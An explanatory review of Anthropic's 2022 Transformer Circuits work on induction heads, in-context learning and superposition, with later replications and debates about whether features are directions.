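# Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in 2022: from induction heads to superposition

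## Transformers, features and Olah's essay on interpretable bases

The Transformer Circuits Thread is a website where researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, publish attempts to reverse engineer such models. A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training leaves it with up to hundreds of billions of numbers, its parameters, that nobody chose by hand, and the field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out what algorithm those numbers carry out. The site continues the Circuits thread, a series that ran from March 2020 to April 2021 in the online journal Distill and took apart a vision model called InceptionV1. Distill then went on hiatus, so the researchers set up a site of their own. It opened in December 2021 with *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues. Four publications followed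 in 2022:

- *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 8 March
- *Softmax Linear Units*, 27 June
- *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an essay by Chris Olah, who had led the 2021 project, 27 June
- *Toy Models of Superposition*, 14 September

The three papers report experiments. Olah's essay contains none, but it gives the reasoning that makes sense of the experiments.

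### How a transformer works

The transformer is the design behind most current language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it keeps a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. Elhage and colleagues call this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from it, does a computation and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model turns each token's vector into probabilities for the next token.

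Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over a lot of text. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats, the probability of the right token has risen by a factor of about 1.1.

Attention layers alternate with MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention layer contains several attention heads, and only heads move information from one token to another. The output of a head at token i is

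h(x)ᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at token j, which is either token i itself or an earlier one. The weight Aᵢⱼ is how strongly the head attends from i to j, and it depends on two other matrices, W_Q and W_K. The product W_O W_V fixes what the head copies from j once it attends there. Which tokens a head attends to and what it copies are therefore separate computations, and one can study each alone.

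The separation can cause odd errors. Suppose a head attends from both "in" and "at" to an earlier "keep", and attending to "keep" makes "mind" and "bay" more likely. The head then helps predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in small models.

An MLP layer processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a fixed nonlinear function (the activation function), and multiplies the results by a second matrix to return to the size of the residual stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream.

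### What the 2021 paper could and could not take apart

Elhage and colleagues trained models without MLP layers, using only zero, one or two layers of attention heads. With the attention weights held fixed, these models consist only of matrix multiplication and addition, so the output is a linear function of the input tokens. The product of the layers then expands into a sum of paths, each running from an input token, through some heads or none, to the output.

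A transformer with no layers can only use a table of which token tends to follow which. One layer adds patterns such as "keep … in mind", where an earlier token changes the odds for the next one. In two-layer models, heads in the second layer can use the output of heads in the first. The researchers found induction heads in these models, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

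How far this counts as understanding is debatable. The table of what a single head copies has about 2.5 billion entries, and Elhage and colleagues compared understanding it to understanding a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is clear but nobody can keep all of it in mind. Anthropic researchers who tried to reproduce the tables years later reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the results depended on small details of training. In their best runs, 25 to 75% of the three-token patterns made sense, and they advised suspicion of any table where fewer than about 10% did.

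The expansion does not work for an MLP layer, because a nonlinear function sits between its two matrices and one cannot multiply them together. One can still list the tokens that activate a neuron and, in the last layer, the outputs it promotes. These lists explain something only if the neuron has a meaning of its own, and Elhage and colleagues had found few that did. The exceptions were about 5% of the way into the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. MLP layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads interact with them, so the method applied to less than one third of the parameters.

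### Olah's analogy with compiled programs

Olah approached the obstacle by asking how people reverse engineer ordinary software. In his analogy, a network's parameters are a compiled program and its architecture is the processor that runs it. The activations are the program's memory, and neurons or feature directions are its variables.

Olah's argument begins with the size of the input space, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. This means nobody can understand a network by going through what it does on every input. Olah had once hoped to avoid this problem by looking only at realistic inputs, which fill a much smaller region. But that region is still vast, since any object might enter any photograph from any side. Programmers face the same problem with ordinary programs and solve it by reading the code, which, like a network's parameters, is finite however many inputs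 there are.

However, each parameter only describes how one activation affects another, so one cannot understand it without understanding those activations, just as "y = x + 5" means nothing until one knows what x and y are. The activations also form a high-dimensional space, so the exponential problem returns unless one can split them into parts that can be understood separately. Attention-only models avoid this problem because one can describe everything they do in terms of input and output tokens, whose meaning is plain. Olah concluded that, for other networks, finding the parts is arguably the central task of the field.

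Some layers have natural directions in which to look for features, but word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the start of a model, don't. One direction in the embedding space might track singular against plural and another male against female, and these directions need not line up with the coordinates. If all the vectors are rotated, and the matrices that read them are rotated to match, the model's output stays the same, even though each coordinate is now a different mixture of number and gender. The embedding space therefore has no privileged basis, and neither does the residual stream.

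The neurons of an MLP layer form a privileged basis because the activation function acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU, a simple activation function, sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU does not change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Because the result depends on the coordinates, the layer encourages features to align with individual neurons, much as processors that work on bytes encourage programs to keep related information in one byte.

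Features often fail to line up with individual neurons. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both the heads of cats and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. When this neuron is active, the picture may contain a cat or a car, and its outgoing weights have no single interpretation either. Anthropic's favoured explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

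All this depends on the meaning of "feature", which Olah found surprisingly hard to define. He rejected the broadest definition, any function of the input, because it makes a detector for "car and cat" as good a feature as a detector for "car". A narrower definition takes features to be properties that people can put into words and that the network encodes as directions, but this excludes any feature for which people have no concept. He preferred to define features as the "independent units" into which a representation decomposes. He also suggested that features are whatever would have dedicated neurons if the network had enough of them. These last two definitions don't rely on human concepts, but they assume that independent units exist.

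Other researchers expected modularity, the division of a network into components with separate jobs, to matter more. Olah thought that features make understanding possible and that modularity would help after that. A program written as one giant function is hard to read, but one whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables would be "terrifying". If researchers could find the features, each parameter would be a small module linking two of them. Olah presented these points only as intuitions about software.

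### Are features directions?

Olah introduced the division into features as something to "assume for a moment". Later work has tested his assumptions that each feature is a single direction and that features account for everything a network represents.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, such as breeds of dog. They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild activations from a few active units, and grouped the learned directions that lay close together. In GPT-2 the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each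 formed a circle in calendar order.

To find out whether models use such circles, Engels and colleagues asked them questions like "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly; Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. The researchers then moved the activation from one day's place on the circle to another's and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as swapping the whole activation. But few other groups made sense as multidimensional features, and the researchers could not tell why.

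Olah replied in July 2024, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. He conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He argued that only the second was essential. It requires that a network represent several features at once by adding their vectors, and a more intense feature by scaling its vector up. A circle can meet both conditions, since each point on it defines a ray from zero. Engels and colleagues agreed that their circles are linear in this sense. To test whether the weekdays are one circular feature or a collection of separate directions, Olah proposed checking whether "midnight on Tuesday" falls between Tuesday and Wednesday.

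Engels and colleagues had seen hints that it might, since "very early" and "very late" nudged a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this more closely in Llama-3.1-8B in *Spokes, not a Ring*. Clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days lie 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size off the circle changed it by one to two hours. On this evidence, the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a ring. Gupta and colleagues caution that weekdays are already discrete, and that a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

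A model can also have a circular representation without using it to do the arithmetic. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that when Llama-3.1-8B has to name the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from month questions into plain addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never gave a month. This limits what the earlier interventions can show, because the circle may carry the day or month that the question names while the calculation happens elsewhere. But the addition also uses circular features, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, so one dimension per feature is still too few.

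Anthropic's own researchers have since reported curved features. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, including Olah, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025). The model's running count of characters lies along a curve in a few dimensions, and families of sparse features divide the curve into stretches.

The claim that features account for everything is harder to test. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith (2024) distinguished the weak hypothesis that networks represent some or many features as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all features that way. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, thought the weak hypothesis was well supported. But finding more directions does little to support the strong one.

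One of Smith's objections draws on Olah's analogy between networks and programs. Programs contain variables, such as loop counters, that correspond to nothing in the input or output. If networks have them too, researchers will misread them by using the usual method of judging each feature by the text that activates it. Smith also doubted that the world is naturally divided into simple concepts. A network might represent three colours and three shapes with six directions, but a large enough dictionary could instead list all nine coloured shapes, which would be a worse explanation of the network.

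The deepest objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If a chess player chooses a move by consulting an inner picture of the board, something must still choose a move on that inner board. The regress must end in machinery that produces good moves without containing any statement of why they are good. Smith's example was AlphaZero, a chess program that may prefer a move only because a long search favoured it. The example shows that a system can work this way, but it is weaker evidence about language models. Smith would have been fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in their weights.

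One reader replied that existing methods cannot distinguish a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people cannot interpret. Smith answered that a mechanism with a clear function that did not fit the hypothesis would count against it, and cited the circles found by Engels and colleagues. Olah's wider definition accommodates those circles, which illustrates Smith's other complaint, that no result can refute the hypothesis if "feature" is defined vaguely enough. In a later retrospective, Smith wished the original title had said "is wrong" and thought the regress was probably always fatal to versions in which people can understand what every feature means. A version that leaves open what the directions mean seemed more defensible.

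The dispute matters for safety. If only the weak hypothesis holds, researchers may still find particular worrying features, but they can't guarantee that a model is safe by listing and checking every feature, which requires the strong hypothesis.

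## Induction heads and in-context learning

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models without MLP layers. Three months later, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that such heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. In-context learning is a model's use of the text it has already read to predict what comes next, without changing its parameters.

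### How an induction head works

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next token. An induction head makes "sat" more likely, because "sat" followed "cat" the last time. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The residual stream at "sat" then contains a mark that means, roughly, "preceded by cat".
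2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the second "cat" with the marks on all earlier tokens. The mark at "sat" matches, so the head attends to "sat".
3. The head copies "sat" towards the output, which raises its probability.

If the next token is "sat", the same steps make "on" more likely, and this continues to the end of the sentence. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, so it is more than a table of which word tends to follow which.

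One layer is not enough because a head sets its attention by comparing the residual streams of two tokens. In the first layer, the stream at "sat" holds information only about "sat", not about the "cat" before it. A head in an earlier layer has to add that information first. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 of a different mechanism that also needs two layers. In this mechanism, an earlier head copies the position of the first "cat" to the second one, and the induction head then attends to the position after the first "cat".

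Nobody could trace these steps through the weights of a model with MLP layers, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour. They fed each model a sequence of random tokens and then the same sequence again. On such input, an induction head attends from a token to whatever followed that token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises the output score of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens rule out heads that succeed because certain words usually go together. Heads have these two properties to varying degrees, so in practice researchers score every head and study the highest-scoring ones.

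### Two meanings of in-context learning

Since GPT-3 made the term popular in 2020, most people have used "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, where the prompt gives a few examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the model continues with a new case. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, the average loss at the 50th token minus the average loss at the 500th, because later tokens in a text are easier to predict.

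After training, this difference is about 0.4 nats in their models. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the model typically gives the right token 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The measure doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but it can't show which abilities produce the improvement. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged this drawback, and much of the later dispute comes from it.

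### The six arguments

The evidence came from 34 transformers with one to 40 layers, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters. The researchers saved snapshots of each model during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed a head and measured what changed.

The first argument is based on timing. In models with more than one layer, in-context learning rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. Changes in individual predictions were also consistent with induction heads. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. But a third factor could have caused both the rise in in-context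 learning and the formation of induction heads. Models may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads as only one result. The researchers also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, which makes the matching timing less surprising.

To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture. A head matches the current token against a vector called a key at each earlier token. In the "smeared key" models, the key at token j became a mixture of its own and its neighbour's:

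kⱼ ← σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The key at "sat" can now carry a trace of "cat" without an earlier head, so a single layer is enough for induction. Ordinary one-layer models never show the jump, but one-layer models with smeared keys did, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. Induction is therefore enough to produce a jump in small models. Larger models might still use other mechanisms as well.

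The ablations are the best evidence, but they cover only the small models. In models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Removing other heads usually increased measured in-context learning, probably because damage to ordinary prediction leaves more for context to contribute. Ablations are harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, since removing a head can also disrupt neurons that depend on it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) supports this. In eight small open models, removing the top induction head hurt the copying of repeated text, but removing the MLP layer beside it did about as much damage or more.

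In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that passed the test on random tokens and also attended from a sentence in one language to the word that should come next in its translation. Another head handled invented lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model had to predict the number, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. So some induction heads do more than literal copying, but a few examples aren't enough to tell how much of a large model's in-context learning they explain.

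The last two arguments are inferences. The first is based on how the heads work. A head that finds earlier cases and copies what followed should help more as the text grows, since it has more cases to draw on. The same mechanism could work on abstract features instead of exact tokens, which would produce heads like those in the examples. The second is that the training curves of small and large models look alike, so the simplest assumption is that the mechanism is the same.

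Olsson and colleagues graded their own case as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The main rival explanation considered in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" concerns whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. Large models have many more heads than small ones, and other kinds of head that work in combination across layers may form at the same time as induction heads. Above some model size, these other heads could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do.

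### Replications

Two outside researchers reported replications in comments published with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found both previous-token heads and induction heads in two-layer models without MLP layers. To test the account of what these heads do, Redwood replaced each head's attention with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token avoided 99% of the increase. For the induction head, attending to the first token of the text and to exact matches avoided about 65%, and also matching on the last two tokens added another 10%. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards.

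Redwood later applied a stricter method in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*. Causal scrubbing replaces every activation that a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with one from a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as before. According to the study notes *Causal Scrubbing, 2022*, a hypothesis much like the one in the paper explained only 35% of performance. This rose to 86% after several changes to the hypothesis, including letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. The simple account is right about the main steps, but even in a two-layer model, real induction heads use more of the context than it describes.

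### Few-shot learning depends mostly on other heads

Eric Todd and colleagues described a different mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They averaged the outputs of certain heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as giving antonyms. When they added this average, the function vector, to the model's activations on a prompt without demonstrations, the model performed the task. Only some of the heads that produce these vectors are induction heads.

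Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% for both this score and the induction score. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads.

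Because of this correlation, ablating the top induction heads also removes some function vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In models above 345 million parameters, however, removing induction heads affected the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500 more than removing function vector heads did, although the two effects became closer as models grew.

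Most of the apparent contradiction with Olsson and colleagues therefore comes from different meanings of "in-context learning." Their ablations concerned the loss measure, and the later results also show that induction heads matter on that measure. The later results do contradict the common reading of the paper, that induction heads also drive few-shot learning. Even this calls for some caution, because the heads that Yin and Steinhardt spared may include ones like the pattern-matching head in the 13-billion-parameter model, which meets the definition of an induction head but also does something more abstract. Their finding is about heads that do induction and little else.

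Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same split in three models of about 3 billion parameters. One was an ordinary transformer, one was grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one applied a block of layers twice. In all three, removing function vector heads did more harm to few-shot performance, while removing induction heads did more harm to the loss measure. But the grown and looped models relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did on both measures, so the relative importance of the two kinds of head depends partly on the architecture.

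They also found that removing 9% of the ordinary model's heads hurt its predictions of late tokens more if those were function vector heads than if they were induction heads. However, the damage from removing function vector heads was much the same from early in the text onwards, so most of it cancels in the loss measure, which subtracts the loss at token 500 from the loss at token 50. The measure does detect the damage from removing induction heads, because that damage grew with position.

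The measure is also nearly the same for weak and strong models. Olsson and colleagues were puzzled that it was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although large models predict every token better. They found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the span that the measure covers.

### Copying words and copying meanings

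Olsson and colleagues suggested that a single mechanism might cover both literal copying and looser tasks such as translation. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that different heads mostly handle the two kinds of task. Token induction heads copy one token at a time. Concept induction heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", where the model has assembled its meaning, and copy the whole word. The researchers distinguished the two types by testing whether a head's output makes only the next token more likely or also the one after it.

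In Llama-2-7b, removing the token heads ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation intact. Removing the concept heads damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but not literal copying. Without 32 of its token heads, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to repeat. Llama-3-8b, treated the same way, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9b, and a few heads seemed to do both kinds of copying.

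Function vector heads have a third role. The researchers took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translates "child" from Spanish into Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translates another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then produced the Chinese word for "child". In other prompts, inserting the outputs of function vector heads changed the output language but not the word being translated. This suggests that concept heads carry the meaning to be translated and function vector heads carry the task to perform on it. Few-shot translation needs both, which helps to explain why removing token induction heads impairs it so little.

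Induction heads remain essential for tasks that can only be solved by matching earlier tokens. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) also found that removing heads that match prefixes from a speech model greatly reduced its in-context learning.

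Context may also help without copying. In a preliminary note from September 2025, Adam Jermyn and Wes Gurnee of Anthropic compared the features active in English paragraphs with those active in their French translations. The overlap was larger for the last sentence than for the first. For unrelated paragraphs, it was smaller for the last sentence, so features that merely track position don't explain the increase. They concluded that the model understands a text more fully as it reads more of it. They didn't test which heads are responsible.

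### Is the jump in training necessary?

There is also a factual dispute about how few-shot learning develops. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started out with high induction scores, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared. Yin and Steinhardt speculated that induction is a stepping stone that models use until they learn something better.

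Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested a related idea by training two models with a billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, 31.7% of the total, which weakened the training signal for copying. That model's accuracy at repeating random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. It never showed the sudden jump, and only one of its 128 heads ever reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with 12 in the ordinary model.

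The model still learned from examples. On 34 tasks whose answers have to be worked out, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of other countries, it averaged 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When Şahin and colleagues kept the right answer out of the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The ability emerged at about the same point in training in both models. Meanwhile, the model's score on the loss measure got worse. When the researchers restricted that measure to tokens that copying could not predict, it showed no sudden jump even in the ordinary model.

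So the jump mainly shows when models learn copying, and they can acquire at least some few-shot abilities without it. This doesn't completely rule out the stepping-stone idea, because some weak prefix matching survived. The main comparison also used only one training run per condition, and both models did poorly on many of the tasks.

The timing of the jump turns out to depend on the training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens N at which induction heads form follows

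N = T · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of texts per training step, C is their length in tokens and T is a constant. Predicted and observed values correlated at 0.986, and model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. This weakens the argument from small models to large ones. Olsson and colleagues had trained models of very different sizes with similar settings, so one would expect them all to change at about the same time, whatever induction heads go on to do in each.

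The formation of induction heads also depends on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads became weaker when fewer texts contained repeated pairs of tokens, and that none formed when texts were 16 tokens long or shorter. Lieberum had seen a model learn induction from sequences of only four tokens, but his data were artificial. Together, the two results support his 2022 suspicion that the minimum length depends on how useful induction is for the data.

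## Toy Models of Superposition: storing more features than dimensions

Olah's June 2022 essay favoured superposition as the explanation for polysemantic neurons, but nobody had clearly shown that neural networks use it. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to understand completely. They invented the features themselves, so they could check how each network stored them.

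### The hypothesis and its sources

Under the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles to each other. When one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This error, called interference, matters less when features are sparse, because few are active at once.

Elhage and colleagues trace the idea of superposition to Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the embedding of a word with several senses is a sum of vectors, one for each sense. Researchers on Distill's Circuits thread later used the idea to explain polysemantic neurons in vision models.

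Two mathematical results make the hypothesis plausible. First, a space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Second, research in compressed sensing shows that a long list of numbers can often be recovered from a few measurements if most of the numbers are zero.

A network can store fewer features than the exponential count implies, because it also has to read them back when several are active. For a fixed sparsity, the number of recoverable features can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although the number of features per dimension can rise steeply as features become sparser.

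### The model

The toy model compresses n features into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that stores feature i. The transpose of W reads the features back, and b is a list of adjustable constants called biases. Training minimises the average of Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

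In one example, the model has two dimensions for five features of decreasing importance. If the features are always active, it stores only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon. A linear model, which lacks the ReLU, stores only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

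### Why the ReLU matters

The simplest case has two equally important features and one dimension. The following calculation is not from the paper. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active.

With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the model stores x₁ − x₂ and outputs ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only x₁ is active, the first output is x₁ and the ReLU turns the second from −x₁ into 0, so both are correct. Errors arise only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values, and the squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. The expected loss is therefore p²/3.

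The alternative is to store one feature perfectly and always guess the mean of the other, p/2. The loss is then the variance of the dropped feature, p/3 − p²/4. Superposition has a lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 with superposition and 0.031 with one feature dropped.

Without the ReLU, the second output would stay at −x₁, so each feature would interfere with the other whenever it was active. Even with the best bias, storing both would give exactly twice the loss of dropping one, at any sparsity. Elhage and colleagues note that, more generally, a linear model never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

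In larger models, if features are sparse enough, most inputs with any active features have only one. On these inputs, the ReLU removes all negative interference. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, though it weakens the real signals a little.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze a similar case in which features are either on or off, and superposition is the better solution when p is below 1/2. They add that the best linear readout recovers only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations. Because of this limit, a poor result from a probe does not prove that the feature is absent.

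### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

Elhage and colleagues trained models with two features and only one dimension to see when the features would share it. They varied the sparsity of both features and made the second between a tenth and ten times as important as the first. The model either ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension, and the outcome changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied. They also calculated the losses for the candidate solutions and found a similar pattern. The best solution changes where two loss curves cross, so the weights jump from one arrangement to another.

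They also measured what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. In an opposite pair of equal length, each feature has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Three directions spaced evenly in a plane give 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

In models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few such fractions. Besides 1/2 and 2/3, they clustered at 3/4 (tetrahedra), 2/5 (pentagons) and 3/8 (square antiprisms, which are cubes with one face twisted). Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons would spread out on a sphere.

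These features were independent, which real features rarely are. When some features tended to occur together, the models tended to store them at right angles. If there were too few dimensions for that, the models stored them side by side, and with even fewer dimensions, merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together were usually stored in opposite directions, where their interference does the least harm.

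Elhage and colleagues called the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and thought there was a good chance it was partly specific to their model. They were more confident that superposition, and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, would carry over to real networks.

### Replications and refinements

Several outside researchers repeated the experiments, and their comments appear with the paper. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI reproduced the basic results, the clusters of fractions and the sudden jumps features make between fractions during training. Spencer Becker-Kahn of the Future of Humanity Institute reproduced some of the main graphs. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student in Tübingen, replicated the basic results and the experiments on layers with a privileged basis. These replications make a programming error unlikely, but they do not show that larger networks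 behave the same way.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the case of two features and one dimension exactly, leaving out the biases, and found a solution that Toy Models of Superposition had missed. When both features are important and often active, both weights can be close to 1/√2. The model then returns the average of the two features for each of them. The arithmetic above shows why this can lower the loss. Without a bias, a model that drops a feature has to output zero for it, which gives a loss of p/3, while averaging gives a loss of only p/3 − p²/4. McGrath also found that the loss can have two separate minima, which might explain the jumps during training.

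Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research replicated the transitions and found that they depend strongly on the activation function. Redwood's follow-up paper, *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022), explains the transitions as the result of limited capacity. The fractions D, which the paper calls capacities, can add up to at most the number of dimensions. Training divides capacity so that a little more would reduce the loss equally for all features that share dimensions. Features that matter enough get the maximum capacity of 1, and those that matter too little get none.

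They worked this out for a model that squares its activations. In that model, a feature of importance v shares dimensions when

2λ/(k − 1) < v < λ

where λ is a threshold proportional to the square root of the benefit that a little extra capacity brings at the optimum. The number k is the kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a feature that is usually near zero but sometimes large. When k is 3 or less, no value of v satisfies the condition, so superposition never occurs. As k rises, the range widens. This model also produced one large, irregular group of directions instead of small regular shapes, which supports the caution about geometry.

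### Computing with features in superposition

The networks described so far only stored features and read them back. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 40 neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which could now be negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact solution needs two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features.

When features were active 30% of the time or more, each neuron responded to a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 0.1%, all of them were highly polysemantic, and the network computed approximate answers for more features than it had neurons. Between these extremes, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons.

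Part of the method is visible in the weights. One neuron reads feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −1/2, then writes to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. A therefore disturbs B's output strongly, but B hardly disturbs A's. A second neuron pushes B's output down when A would wrongly raise it, and the final ReLU turns the negative result into zero.

Later experiments reviewed by Shi and colleagues show that whether training finds such solutions depends on the task and the loss. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. But Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the training target also included a linear mixture of the features, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the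 mixture.

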